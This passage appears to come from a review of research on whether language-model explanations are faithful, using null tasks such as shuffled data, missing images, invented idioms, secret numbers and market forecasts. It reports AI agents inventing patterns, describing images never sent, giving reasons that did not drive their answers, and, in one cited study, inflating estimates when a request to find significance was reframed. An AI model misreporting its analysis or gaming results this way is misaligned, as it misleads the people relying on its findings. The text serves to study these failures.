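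*Prompting Language Models for Linguistic Structure* (2022) shows how strong this prior knowledge can be. The researchers gave GPT-NeoX, an open model, examples in which they had consistently swapped the names of the parts of speech, so that nouns might always carry the name of another category. The labels were not random, and the model could have learned them from the examples, but its score fell by 50.5%. In 61.4% of its mistakes, it gave the word's true label. With arbitrary numbers as labels, the score fell by only 25.8%, presumably because numbers don't conflict with what the model knows about grammar.

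Examples in the prompt influence larger models more. Wei and colleagues reported in *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently* (2023) that small models ignored reversed labels, such as "negative" for favourable reviews, while large models could follow them. The finding that random labels hardly matter therefore doesn't hold for every model and task.

To create a null task, the researcher has to randomise the labels in the examples and the final label, as with the thirteenth email, and use labels with no natural meaning, such as A and B. If only the example labels are random, a model can ignore the examples and still be right, because a film review is favourable or unfavourable whatever labels the other reviews carry.

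The three studies measured the models' answers but did not ask for explanations, so they did not test faithfulness directly. Asking for explanations would make these experiments a useful test. If a model's explanation is that it followed the examples, but its answer stays the same whenever the researcher reshuffles their labels, the explanation is probably unfaithful. If the answer changes with the labels, the same explanation could be faithful, even though random labels are no guide to the right answer.

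### AI analysts given data without an effect

The closest substitute comes from tests of AI agents that analyse data by writing and running code, and then explain their conclusions. Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, tested an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex on 11 published data sets, each with a yes-or-no question. They shuffled every column separately, which keeps each column's values but breaks all relationships between columns. The agent had to give a score from 0 (a strong "no") to 100 (a strong "yes") and explain it. They told it to answer "no" if it lacked evidence of a relationship.

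The agent passed this null test on average. Across 100 runs on each shuffled data set, its mean score ranged from 7 to 32, always on the "no" side. On the original data, its mean score was above 50 for six of the 11 questions, so it was not simply answering "no" to everything. In another positive control, which used simulated outcomes with a known signal strength, its scores generally moved in the right direction as the signal grew.

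The results on one data set also show that the agent used the data and not just its memory of published results. When asked whether lecturers' beauty affects their student ratings, the agent gave an average score of 70 on the original data and 7 on the shuffled data. An explanation that attributes the first answer to the data is therefore at least broadly right.

Individual runs were less reliable. In one, the agent had to say whether having children makes extramarital affairs less likely. In the shuffled data, 25.7% of people without children and 24.7% of people with children had had an affair. The agent's two statistical tests gave p-values of 0.78 and 0.87, so chance alone would often produce differences this large. The agent still scored the question 80 and wrote that the data "provide evidence that having children is associated with a lower likelihood" of affairs. A reader who understands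 p-values could see from the explanation itself that it is ungrounded.

In another run, the agent was asked whether age, sex and help from others influence how efficiently chimpanzees crack nuts. It tried several statistical models, found a p-value of 0.012 for sex in one of them and answered with a weak "yes", a score of 60. It reported that age and help were not significant and that another model showed no effects at all. This explanation may well be faithful, since it cites the result that apparently led to the answer. It is still ungrounded, because the shuffling had destroyed any real relationship and the agent gave too much weight to the best of several tests. Rewolinski and colleagues attribute the vast majority of the false "yes" answers to one of these two errors.

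The agent's doubts predicted its errors poorly. A second copy of the agent reviewed each analysis and estimated how many of 100 repetitions would give a more positive answer. On shuffled data, its estimates correlated at only 0.18 with the actual share of repetitions that did.

Models can invent more when the request is open-ended. In *The era of the statisticAIn?*, Kucharski simulated 100 people with random characteristics and habits, then asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, whether the data contained any interesting patterns. Claude Code reported that people with more education had fewer leisure activities, and suggested that postgraduates might have more flexible schedules. When Kucharski asked whether the analysis was robust given so many comparisons, Claude corrected for about 25 tests and withdrew the finding.

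In a new session with the same data, the agent reported that women had twice as many leisure activities as men, with a p-value of 0.0001, and suggested that women might count more activities as leisure. This result would survive a correction for 25 tests, but it is hard to reconcile with the first session, where the agent described a p-value of 0.019 as the strongest result of all its comparisons. In at least one session, the agent probably missed a comparison or calculated it wrongly. Two sessions without a positive control can't establish how often an agent will supply social causes for differences between fictitious people, but they show how readily it can do so.

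Agents do offer one advantage for testing faithfulness, because a researcher can compare an agent's account of its analysis with the code it ran. When Claude withdrew the first finding, for example, it said that it had chosen the two most extreme groups after seeing the pattern. The code can't show why Claude chose those groups, but it can show whether Claude misreported which tests it ran or in what order.

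Models may do better when someone else has already done the analysis. Balani and Panda (2026), in *Reporting Under Pressure*, gave a model finished summaries of statistical results and collected 480 reports, 30 for each combination of four kinds of result and four instructions. Another AI model, which had the correct interpretation, judged the reports. One summary described a study that was large enough to detect an effect but found none. None of the 30 reports on this study misstated the result under a neutral instruction, and none did when the instruction was to give "any possible evidence" of significance and the most persuasive positive case. The model had no raw data to search, so it could not arrive at false findings the way Claude Code did.

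In the positive control, where the data contained a real and consistent effect, the model reported the effect correctly in all 30 neutral runs. When told to be as brutally critical as possible, it wrongly cast doubt on the effect in 29 of 30 reports, citing features such as the sample size, which had been the same in the neutral runs. The instruction caused the change, so a report that gives those features as the reason for its doubts leaves out the main cause. This is better evidence of unfaithful explanation than any of the invented patterns, although the prompt had asked for one-sided criticism and a reader who saw the prompt would not be misled.

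Balani and Panda's figures on tone are less trustworthy. The judge marked 97% of those reports as reaching the wrong conclusion and 100% as differing only in tone, which can't both be true under the researchers' definitions.

Balani and Panda also describe an experiment by Asher and colleagues (2026), who gave two coding agents four published political science data sets that showed little or no effect. The agents refused when asked directly to produce significant results. But when the prompt described searching for such results as a way of reporting uncertainty, they tried many versions of the analysis and inflated the estimates.

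Similar influences can be hard to see in a finished report. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) did not use a null task, but gave agents with different personas the same real data to analyse. The agents often reached opposing conclusions that matched their personas' beliefs. Independent AI reviewers approved the methods in 86% of the reports, and a majority of human experts approved 78%. Because the persona helped cause the conclusion, a report that justifies it only by the data and methods gives an incomplete account of the agent's reasons, even if every step in the analysis is defensible.

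## Language models asked about evidence that was never supplied

Shuffled data still gives a model something to analyse, but researchers have also asked models about evidence that does not exist, such as a photograph that was never attached, a made-up proverb or a secret number the model never chose.

### Pictures that nobody sent

*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 200 questions about images that were never attached, covering 20 subjects from chest X-rays to number plates. GPT-5 judged the replies and counted one as a mirage if it neither mentioned the missing image nor expressed any uncertainty. The models, which included GPT-5 itself, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, produced mirages more than 60% of the time on average.

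The replies were often very specific, even though the models had received no images. Gemini 3 Pro reported a Texas number plate reading BYR 3342 and a crowd of exactly 98 people. When the researchers asked which celestial object an image showed, three models named Saturn, Mars and the Moon, citing rings, a polar ice cap and cratered highlands respectively.

The invented features may still have influenced the answer. A model that has just written "prominent rings" is more likely to write "Saturn" next. The answer then depends on the written reasoning, even though that reasoning is false about where the rings came from. Asadi and colleagues did not edit the descriptions to test how often this happens.

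The wording of the request made a large difference. When the researchers added a common instruction to base statements on the visual evidence, most models produced mirages 90% to 100% of the time. The companies' own chat apps detected missing images more often than the same models did through the developer interface, but this advantage disappeared when the message mentioned an attachment.

In a separate test, the researchers asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose five kinds of medical image, 200 times each, without supplying any images. "Normal" and no diagnosis were among the most common responses, but diseases, including heart attacks and melanoma, were more common in total. The prompt pushed the model towards an answer by stating that there was one attachment and asking for a final diagnosis. The skew towards disease may also arise because people tend to photograph moles that worry them. Even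 so, a patient whose photograph failed to upload could receive a diagnosis of melanoma.

### What the question gives away

A question may still contain clues after its image is removed, so removing the image doesn't necessarily create a null task. If a question describes a heavy smoker who is losing weight and coughing blood, for example, "lung cancer" is a good guess without the scan. Asadi and colleagues gave four models the questions from six standard tests of visual understanding, but without the images. On average, the models kept 70% to 80% of their normal accuracy.

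This figure makes the clues look more informative than they are, because it includes lucky guesses. A fairer measure subtracts the accuracy expected from guessing:

share kept beyond guessing = (accuracy without images − chance) / (accuracy with images − chance)

The table below applies this to three of the tests, using the scores Asadi and colleagues report. Chance is assumed to be 20% for the microscopy and medical tests, which have up to five options per question, and 25% for the academic test, which has four.

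| Test | Model | Without images | With images | Share kept | Share kept beyond guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microscopy (MicroVQA) | GPT-5.1 | 43.8% | 61.5% | 71% | 57% |
| Microscopy (MicroVQA) | Gemini 3 Pro | 32.1% | 68.8% | 47% | 25% |
| Medicine (MedXpertQA-MM) | GPT-5.1 | 43.9% | 65.5% | 67% | 52% |
| Medicine (MedXpertQA-MM) | Gemini 3 Pro | 37.9% | 77.8% | 49% | 31% |
| Academic subjects (MMMU-Pro) | GPT-5.1 | 47.9% | 76.0% | 63% | 45% |
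| Academic subjects (MMMU-Pro) | Gemini 3 Pro | 44.6% | 81.0% | 55% | 35% |

Without the images, both models still clearly beat guessing, but GPT-5.1 kept only about half of its advantage over guessing, and Gemini 3 Pro kept a third or less on average. Gemini's scores conflict with the paper's statement that every model's score without images was larger than the gain from adding them. On the microscopy test, Gemini scored 32.1% without images and gained 36.7 points with them.

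Asadi and colleagues trained a much smaller, text-only model, a 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, on 100,000 questions and answers from a chest X-ray test. On new questions from the same test, it beat all the leading models that could process the X-rays, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. Its explanations were sometimes indistinguishable from the reference ones. The model had been trained on the test's textual patterns, which the radiologists presumably had not, so the result reveals a flaw in the test and is little evidence of skill at reading X-rays. It also shows that a correct answer and a convincing visual explanation, even together, are not evidence that a model used the image.

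These explanations misstate the cause of the answer, which the random-number explanations may not do. The answers came from clues in the text, but Asadi and colleagues report that models often did not mention such clues and instead described an image that would justify their answer.

GPT-5.1 scored lower on all three tests in the table when it was told that the image was missing. In this version, the researchers said they had removed the image and asked for the model's best guess. On the academic test, it did worse in 23 subjects, better in five and equally well in two. Asadi and colleagues suggest that a model uses subtler patterns in the question when it answers as if an image were present. However, the new instruction also asked for a written reason and may have made the model more cautious, so the cause of the drop is unclear. Researchers who want to know whether a question's wording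 reveals its answer should therefore keep the original prompt and remove only the image.

Asadi and colleagues tried to repair the three tests by deleting every question that GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro or Gemini 3 Pro had answered correctly without the image. This removed 74% to 77% of the questions. Many of those may have contained no clue, because if three models guessed independently among five options, at least one would be right on about half the questions (1 − 0.8³ ≈ 49%). On the remaining microscopy questions, GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% with the images, which is below chance, possibly because its answers still followed misleading clues in the text.

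### Answering from the options alone

Researchers had found a similar problem in multiple-choice tests without images, where language models could score above chance when given the answer options without the question. Models might therefore ignore the question even when they have it. *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?* (Balepur and Rudinger, 2024) tested this with pairs of questions that shared the same two options but had different correct answers. For example, with the options "the sun" and "the rain", the answer would be "the sun" to one question and "the rain" to the other. A model that used only the options would be right half the time.

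Balepur and Rudinger built 820 such questions from existing tests of common sense and gave them to 12 models. The models ranked in nearly the same order as on the original tests, with a rank correlation of about 0.9. Balepur and Rudinger conclude that the models' high rankings were not due to shortcuts in the options. The comparison would not detect a shortcut that all the models used equally, because such a shortcut would leave their ranking unchanged.

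Likewise, a model that can answer a question without an image may still use the image when it has one, and Asadi and colleagues do not claim otherwise. To test whether it does, a researcher could adapt Balepur and Rudinger's design by pairing one question with two images that require different answers. If the model gives the same answer for both, its explanation should not attribute the answer to the image.

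### Newer models and wrong images

*Detect Before You Leap* (Miah, Haque and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on questions from ten existing collections, pairing each question in turn with the right image, a wrong image of the same kind, a wrong image of a different kind and a black rectangle. The right images act as a positive control, which Asadi and colleagues' 200 questions lacked.

In one condition the models answered directly, and in another they first had to classify the image as related to the question, unrelated or blank. Miah and colleagues divide the number of failures by all inputs, including the right images, so their rates can't exceed 75%. The table converts these rates into failures as a share of the unsuitable images.

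| Model | Answered without expressing doubt | Called an unsuitable image related | Classified correctly, all images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76% | 15% | 88% |
| Kimi K3 | 92% | 16% | 87% |
| GPT-5.4 | 97% | 24% | 82% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 98% | 13% | 89% |
| Phi-3.5 Vision | 100% | 12% | 48% |
| BLIP2 | 100% | 100% | 25% |

Newer models still answered most of these questions under the ordinary prompt, but the stronger ones usually identified unsuitable images when prompted to check. This resembles the random number series, where allowing the answer "random" removed most of the invented rules. Many mirages therefore seem to occur because the model accepts the request's assumption that the right image is there. Phi-3.5 rarely accepted an unsuitable image, but only because it called nearly everything unrelated.

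The rates under the ordinary prompt are probably too high. The judge checked replies only for uncertainty, so it would have counted a confident, accurate description of the wrong image as a mirage. In a later study of ten open models, a judge of this kind found mirages in 70% to 98% of replies about unsuitable images. A judge that was also given a description of the image found them in 45% to 88%, and a comparison with human labels suggested that even these rates were too high.

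Miah and colleagues also built a detector that can block an answer when the image doesn't fit the question. It uses CLIP, a separate network that scores how well an image matches a text, and tracks how the match develops from layer to layer. The detector let through 10% of unsuitable images and classified 83.5% of all inputs correctly, compared with 82.1% for CLIP's final score alone. Adding other signals, including the model's own classification, reduced the share of unsuitable images let through to between 8% and 10%. The hardest case was a chest X-ray question shown with the wrong chest X-ray, where the detector's main score was no better than chance. *Mirage Probes* (2026) looks for signs of mirages in the model's internal states instead.

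### Training models to decline

The later study, by Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, traces mirages to the way models learn. During training, a model learns to predict an answer A from a question Q and an image V. The best model that ignores the image has a higher average prediction error than the best model that uses it, but only by

I(A; V | Q) = H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V)

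Here H is the remaining uncertainty about the answer, so the difference is the information that the image adds to the question. Suppose that 90% of the training images for "Is there a fracture?" show one, and that the image always determines the answer. The image then adds only 0.47 bits, compared with 1 bit if half the images showed a fracture. A model therefore gains less from using the image when the answers are more predictable. Ordinary training data also contain no missing or mismatched images, so the model never learns to decline to answer.

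Ahmed and colleagues reduce mirages by training the model in two stages. They first train the part that connects images to text to match each question with its correct image. They then train the model to answer a question when it is shown with the right image and to decline the same question when the image is blank or wrong. In 15 training runs on ten models, the share of unsuitable images that produced a mirage fell from 45–88% to 3–18%.

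The trained models also declined to answer more questions that came with the right image. In four runs on Qwen2.5-VL 7B, this false abstention ranged from 3.5% to 25%, compared with about 3% before training. In one run on another model, InternVL3, it reached 44%, and accuracy fell from 53% to 36%. Judged by mirage rate alone, that run would have looked like the most successful of the 15.

Averaged over the four Qwen runs, mirages fell from 74% to 0.4% for blank images and from 24% to 3.5% for wrong images of a different kind, but only from 38% to 24% for wrong images of the same kind. A model can recognise a blank image without reading the question, but to reject the wrong X-ray it has to check whether the X-ray shows what the question asks about.

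Further experiments on Qwen support the explanation based on training data. Extra training with only the right images raised the mirage rate from 45% to 96%. When the training also included unanswerable questions about the right images, with refusals as the correct replies, the rate was still 77%. The model learned when to decline only after training that included unsuitable images. That training did not clearly improve its use of suitable images. Its score on HallusionBench, which tests whether answers depend on what an image shows, was 56.2% before training and 56.7% after.

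### Sayings that nobody uses

In April 2025, people discovered that Google's AI Overviews, the automatic summaries in its search results, would explain sayings that users had made up. According to Android Authority's *Hilarious gibberish or AI's fatal flaw?* (2025), users only had to type a nonsensical phrase followed by the word "meaning". Engadget's *You can trick Google's AI Overviews into explaining made-up idioms* gives an example in which the summary explained "You can't lick a badger twice" as a warning that nobody falls for the same trick twice.

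This is a reasonable guess at what the words might mean, but the system wrongly presented the phrase as an established saying. If it had presented its answer as an interpretation of the words, its explanation could have been faithful, like that of a model that guesses an invented microbe's traits from its Latin name. These anecdotes can't show how often the summaries made this mistake.

Hosseini, Yousefzadeh and Yaghoobzadeh (2026), in *FFE-Hallu*, ran a similar test with 200 invented Persian idioms and proverbs. Some were real expressions with a word changed. In one, the sun, instead of the moon, "won't stay behind the clouds". Six models had to say whether each expression was genuine. GPT-4.1 accepted 14.5% of the invented expressions and Gemma 3 27B accepted 83%, averaged over two ways of asking.

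The two questions were "is it real?" and "is it fake?". DeepSeek-V3 accepted 63% of the invented expressions with one question and 3.5% with the other. The paper's main text and appendix differ on which question produced which rate, but either way the model usually gave the same one-word answer to both. Using only one question would therefore have made the model appear to accept either most invented expressions or almost none. This part of the study also included no genuine expressions, so it had no positive control.

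A model that rejects most invented expressions may still invent its own. Qwen3 235B accepted only 21% of the invented expressions, but when the researchers asked it for Persian equivalents of English idioms, 94% of its answers were not real Persian idioms. That figure includes literal translations as well as new inventions.

### Secrets that the model never chose

A model may also claim to be keeping a secret. Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, asked 17 models to think of a whole number from 1 to 10 without revealing it. In separate conversations, they then asked whether the number was 1, whether it was 2, and so on, 200 times for each number. An honest model that had chosen a number before the question would say yes only to that number. Whatever its favourite numbers were, the probabilities should therefore add up to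 1:

P(yes to 1) + P(yes to 2) + … + P(yes to 10) = 1

GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3 and several other models said no to every number, so their totals were 0. DeepSeek-R1's total was 0.64. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o reached 1.085, mostly by saying yes to seven. Its total was 2.18 when the range was 1 to 3 and 0.08 when it was 1 to 20, so the 1.085 was not a sign that it had chosen a number.

In an ordinary chat, a model can't store hidden information between turns, because chat systems usually discard its hidden reasoning and each reply depends only on the visible conversation. In *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026) prove that such a model can't reliably host a game of hangman, in which a player guesses the letters of a secret word. Suppose "planet" and "puzzle" both fit the clues so far, and the player asks whether the word contains an A. The right reply is yes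 for "planet" and no for "puzzle", but the conversation is identical in both cases, so the model is equally likely to say yes in both and can't always be right.

They tested this by copying a game after four turns. In one copy, they asked the model to reveal its word. In the others, they asked about that word and four more that also fitted the clues. Four open models confirmed the revealed word and rejected the other four in only 2% to 12% of games. When the researchers kept the hidden reasoning from earlier turns, the figure rose to between 82% and 98%. The models could therefore play the game when they had a record of the word.

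Commercial chat apps had the same problem in November 2025. Gemini 3's reasoning summary first gave the word as "galaxy" but later gave it as "jungle", so Gemini told the player that the word had no A. GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also responded as if they had a word. When the researchers asked, all three replied that they had no stored word, but the question invited that answer, so the replies are weak evidence of self-knowledge.

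The missing choice also matters for research on lying, since a model can't lie about a choice it never made. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) describes a test in which a model had to choose secretly from ten numbered options. Every run had the same conversation up to that point, and therefore the same internal state, so no run could contain its own choice. When the researchers wrote a choice into the conversation and labelled it secret, the model later gave that option about 99.9% of the probability. A model can likewise repeat an option it has already named, but this doesn't show that it had chosen the option before naming it. If the model then gives a reason for its secret choice, the reason is for a choice it didn't make.

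## Language models that predict and explain market prices

Share price forecasters have plenty of public evidence, including company accounts, news reports and decades of past prices, but very little of it helps predict whether a share will rise or fall tomorrow. Every forecast can also be checked against what the price actually did, unlike the choice between fictional companies in Mai and colleagues' investment task.

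### Why the next move is hard to predict

According to the efficient-market hypothesis, prices already reflect the available information. The weak form covers past prices, so last month's chart should not help anyone predict next month's. The semi-strong form covers all public information, including news and company accounts. Suppose a share costs £10 and a public announcement makes it worth £11. Traders who read the announcement will buy at any price below £11, so the price soon rises to about that level, and tomorrow's move then depends on news that nobody has yet.

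If the semi-strong form holds, public information is almost independent of the direction of the next price move, but not completely, partly because investors expect a return for taking risk. Shares therefore rise somewhat more often than they fall, and a model that always predicts a rise can be right more than half the time without any insight. Asking whether a share will beat the market index removes most of this advantage. But a few very successful companies can raise the index so much that most shares lag behind it, and then a model that always predicts "worse than the index" is also right more than half the time.

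Real prices also contain a small signal. If prices always reflected the results of research already, nobody would pay for it. Lopez-Lira and Tang (2023), in *Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?*, had GPT-4 judge headlines about 4,123 US companies, all published after the model's training data ended. Buying shares with good overnight news and betting against those with bad news earned an average of 0.34% a day before trading costs. The effect was strongest for small companies and bad news, and only traders with very low costs could have profited from it.

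The strategy's Sharpe ratio, which divides the return above a safe investment by its variability, fell from 6.54 in late 2021 to 1.22 in early 2024. Lopez-Lira and Tang see this as suggestive evidence that prices adjust faster as more investors use language models.

Chen and Pu (2026), in *Autonomous Market Intelligence*, found a signal in large companies. From April 2025 to January 2026, a model searched the web every trading day and scored about 1,000 US shares. The 20 highest-scoring shares gained about 50% over the period, compared with 26% for the index. The lowest-scoring shares did no worse than the market, which Chen and Pu attribute to companies and social media obscuring bad news. Lopez-Lira and Tang, however, found the strongest signal after bad news, so neither pattern can safely be assumed to hold in other markets and periods.

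*ChatGPT as a Time Capsule* (Lehner and Lopez-Lira, 2026) reports that models can also extract information from old public text that is associated with later returns. Forecasting a share price is therefore only a near-null task. Most reasons for expecting a rise tomorrow are ungrounded, but a researcher can't assume that all of them are, which they could if the task were predicting a coin flip.

### Explaining a move that has already happened

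If a share fell 8% yesterday, the news that caused the fall may be public today, so a correct explanation is possible. However, the person explaining the fall already knows its direction and can choose news that fits.

Economists have had limited success in matching market moves to news. In *What Moves Stock Prices?*, Cutler, Poterba and Summers (1988) found that unexpected changes in the economy explained about a fifth of the variation in monthly US stock returns from 1926 to 1985, and doubted that such news could explain more than a third. They also examined 49 major events that the *New York Times* had reported as important to the market. Prices fell 6.62% on the Monday after President Eisenhower's heart attack in 1955, but responses were small overall. Many of the largest moves came on days without major news.

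Journalists sometimes admit that they cannot explain a market move. In *What Triggers Stock Market Jumps?*, Baker, Bloom and colleagues (2021) studied newspaper reports on the 1,179 days between 1900 and 2023 when the US market moved by at least 2.5%. The reports identified no reason for 17% of these jumps. For a small random sample of ordinary days, 43% of reports gave no reason.

The share of unexplained price jumps has fallen from about 35% to 10% over the past 90 years. Baker and colleagues credit better economic data and more professional reporting. Journalists may also have become more willing to give a reason, although their explanations matched the dates of events such as central bank announcements and elections.

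Professionals can also offer confident advice without any lasting skill at forecasting. In *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), the psychologist Daniel Kahneman describes eight years of results from 25 wealth advisers at one firm. He compared the advisers' rankings in every pair of years, and the 28 correlations averaged 0.01. Performance in one year barely predicted performance in another, though the firm rewarded its advisers as if it did.

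GPT-4 was much better at judging how prices first responded to a headline than at predicting how they moved afterwards. In Lopez-Lira and Tang's study, GPT-4 identified the direction of the initial response to overnight news on 93.3% of days, and to news during trading hours on 88.8%. These figures are for whole portfolios, whose direction is easier to identify than that of single shares because errors partly cancel out. If a model were right about 59% of individual headlines, and its errors were independent, the majority of its answers on 51 headlines would still be right on about 90% of days.

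The headline carries a strong signal about the initial response because it contains the news that moved the price. Judging that response is therefore not a null task, but it could serve as the positive control for one. The same headline carries almost no signal about the following days, so a researcher could ask for the model's reasons in both cases without changing the text.

In *Assessing the Benefits of Optimized Agentic AI Systems for Asset Pricing*, Koijen and Levy (2026) give AI systems a company's earnings announcement and ask them to predict how its share price will respond. The systems don't know the response, so they can't tailor an explanation to it. The best ones explained close to 20% of the variation in returns, compared with 8% for standard methods. Chicago Booth's *How AI Is Helping to Explain Stock-Price Moves* reports about 17%, based on nearly 2,000 announcements in late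 2025.

The models also kept readable notebooks of what they had learned. One lesson was that good results often don't raise the price because investors already expected them. Such rules are more credible than explanations written in hindsight, because the models had to predict price moves they had not seen. But over 80% of the variation remains unexplained, so anyone who attributes a particular move entirely to the earnings call is probably overconfident.

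### How many forecasts a test needs

Small signals make it difficult to tell whether a model has any forecasting skill. Suppose a model is right in 530 of 1,000 independent forecasts for which guessing would be right half the time. Its score lies

z = (0.53 − 0.50) / √(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000) ≈ 1.9

standard errors above chance. This falls just short of the 1.96 needed for significance at the 5% level. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 50% to 56%, so the result is compatible with no skill and with a valuable amount of it.

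Detecting a smaller advantage takes far more forecasts. For a model that is truly right 51% of the time, the number needed for an 80% chance of a significant result is

n = [(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(0.51 × 0.49)) / 0.01]² ≈ 19,600

At one forecast per trading day, this would take about 78 years. Forecasting many shares at once is faster, but shares tend to move together, so the forecasts aren't independent. Suppose the 1,000 forecasts covered 50 shares on each of 20 days, and that whether one forecast was right had a correlation of 0.1 with whether another on the same day was. They would then be worth only about

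1,000 / (1 + 49 × 0.1) ≈ 170

independent forecasts, and z would fall from 1.9 to about 0.8.

A small study that finds no forecasting skill therefore can't establish that a market task has no signal. A researcher who needs a task with no signal can randomly reassign the returns among the headlines, as in label shuffling.

### Poor forecasts and persuasive reasons

Longer reasoning doesn't necessarily help with a signal this weak. In *When Reasoning Fails*, Sodha (2025) compared how well OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-4o mini (which answered without reasoning first) and two simpler statistical methods ranked Indian shares by expected next-day return. GPT-5's rankings got worse as the number of shares rose from 5 to 36. No model ranked shares significantly better than ridge regression, a basic statistical method, though the language models made smaller errors in predicting the size of returns.

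GPT-5 had a fixed reasoning budget of 512 tokens (pieces of words), or only about 14 per share when there are 36 shares. The result may therefore reflect the budget more than any weakness in reasoning. In simulated trading, ridge regression had a Sharpe ratio of 4.16 after costs, which is so high for such a hard task that it casts doubt on the simulation. Sodha didn't record GPT-5's reasoning, so the study can't show whether the model's reasons were faithful.

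*When AI Adds No Signal*, a 2026 workshop paper, tested whether a language model's reading of the news helps group similar shares. The researchers grouped the companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, once by how their prices had moved together and once by a language model's numerical representations of headlines about them. They then used each grouping to predict returns. Predictions from the price-based groups had 14.7% less error than those from the news-based groups. This is evidence that prices contain most of the useful short-term information, but combining news with prices might still improve the predictions.

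Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk (2026), in *Large Language Models and Stock Investing*, examined the models' reasons as well as their forecasts. Each month from April 2025 to January 2026, the two researchers, who work at Spain's securities regulator, asked ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Perplexity to score the 35 companies in the country's main share index. In one version, the models received a simple question, and in another, they received detailed instructions for calculating the score. In a third, a person also reviewed the calculations and had the model correct its mistakes.

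| Method | Average monthly return above the index | Correct on whether shares would beat the index |
|---|---|---|
| Simple question | 0.35% | 55.4% |
| Detailed instructions | 2.24% | 57.9% |
| Instructions and human correction | 3.04% | 57.1% |

The returns come from buying the five highest-scoring shares and betting against the five lowest. The test is short, at ten months. Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk compare the models' accuracy with 50%, although always giving the more common answer might have done better. The reviewers were supposed to use only information from before the month's trading began, but they sometimes kept making corrections after it had started, so they may have seen early price moves.

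Some of the reasoning errors made an explanation ungrounded but not necessarily unfaithful, because the errors may have determined the scores. One model analysed the accounts of Amadeus Fire, a different company from the Amadeus in the index, and another treated a low price relative to earnings as a bad sign instead of a possible bargain.

Other errors show that the written reasoning did not produce the score. One model displayed new calculations but repeated its previous final score. Another corrected a company's figure in its explanation but kept using the old one. A third gave every bank a score of 0.85 instead of calculating each score separately. A reader can detect these unfaithful explanations by redoing the arithmetic, which is rarely possible when the reasons are only in words.

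Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk call the general problem a "fluency trap", because coherent text hides numerical mistakes. They don't report how often the errors occurred, but they found fewer in later models. *Multi-Agent Debate for Explainable Trading* (2026) similarly reports that when several models debated an investment at length, their returns could fall even though their reasoning received the highest possible quality score.

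### Remembered prices

Predicting a past price move is a poor null task if the model learned the outcome in training. Accuracy must stay at chance only if the model has no information about the answer beyond the prompt. A model trained on text about the 2008 financial crisis has such information, even if the prompt includes nothing after September 2008.

Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025), in *The Memorization Problem*, found that GPT-4o could give the exact closing value of the S&P 500 on some past dates. They also asked it whether US economic growth would be above or below its long-run average in given quarters, and told it to use no information from after 2010. It was right 97.6% of the time for quarters before that date and 98.0% for quarters after it, so the instruction evidently had no useful effect. GPT-4o was right for only two of five quarters after its training data ended, though five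 quarters are too few to measure its forecasting ability.

Hiding names and dates didn't reliably help either. GPT-4o identified the furniture company Ethan Allen and the first quarter of 2018 from an earnings call transcript with the company, places, dates and numbers removed. It also recognised Apple, Meta and Microsoft in all of their masked transcripts.

A model that remembers an outcome can give an explanation that is correct and grounded but unfaithful. For example, a model asked to forecast growth for the end of 2008 from earlier data might predict a sharp fall and cite weak consumer spending. Weak spending is a sound reason to expect a fall, but if the model made the prediction because it remembered the published figure, the explanation leaves out the cause. Lopez-Lira and colleagues call this motivated reasoning. Unlike an invented pattern in random data, it can't be detected by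 checking the cited evidence and the final answer.

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025), in *A Test of Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, offer a way to detect the problem. They estimate how familiar a headline is to a model by looking at the fifth of its tokens that the model considered least likely. Even these tend to get fairly high probabilities if the headline appeared in the training data. The researchers then fit

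return = a + b × forecast + c × (forecast × familiarity) + other terms

If *c* is positive, the model's forecasts are more accurate for familiar headlines, which suggests that it has also read about what happened next.

For Meta's Llama 3.3, a forecast one standard deviation more positive was associated with a next-day return 0.197 percentage points higher. Each additional standard deviation of familiarity strengthened this relationship by 0.077 percentage points. In a test of the older Llama 2 on news from after its release, the effect of familiarity was no longer significant, as one would expect if memory had caused the effect.

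In an earlier test, the familiarity measure ranked a text from the training data above one from outside it only 72% of the time. Gao and colleagues' main example is also ambiguous. The headline "Kodak Triples on Loan to Make Covid-19 Drug Ingredients" already mentions the jump in the share price, so a model could call it good news without remembering anything.

Live tests rule out memorization because the outcome doesn't exist yet when the model answers. Chen and Pu, Koijen and Levy, and the Spanish regulators all used them. Studies of how models explain their market forecasts need the same safeguard. Without it, a model could make a correct forecast from memory and attribute it to analysis.

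### Irrelevant pictures and risky choices

*When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong* (Zheng, 2026) tested whether models' investment choices follow from the probabilities they state. Eight OpenAI models, from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4, each played 100 games of six choices between a bond that always paid $3 and a stock that either paid $10 or lost $10. The stock was either good or bad throughout a game, with a 75% chance of paying $10 on each choice if it was good and a 25% chance if it was bad.

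Before each choice, the model saw a picture and described the memories that the picture brought to mind. The instructions said that the picture was unrelated to the investment. The model then answered only "stock" or "bond", learned what the stock had paid, and estimated the probability that the stock was good.

The correct probability is easy to calculate. If the two types are equally likely at the start and the stock has paid out *k* times in *n* choices, then

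P(good) = 1 / (1 + 3ⁿ⁻²ᵏ)

The probability *p* that the stock is good is 0.75 after two payouts in three choices and 0.9 after three in four. The stock's expected payment is 10*p* − 5 dollars, which exceeds the bond's $3 only when *p* is above 0.8. Someone who wants the highest average payment should therefore wait to choose the stock until it has paid out at least two more times than it has lost.

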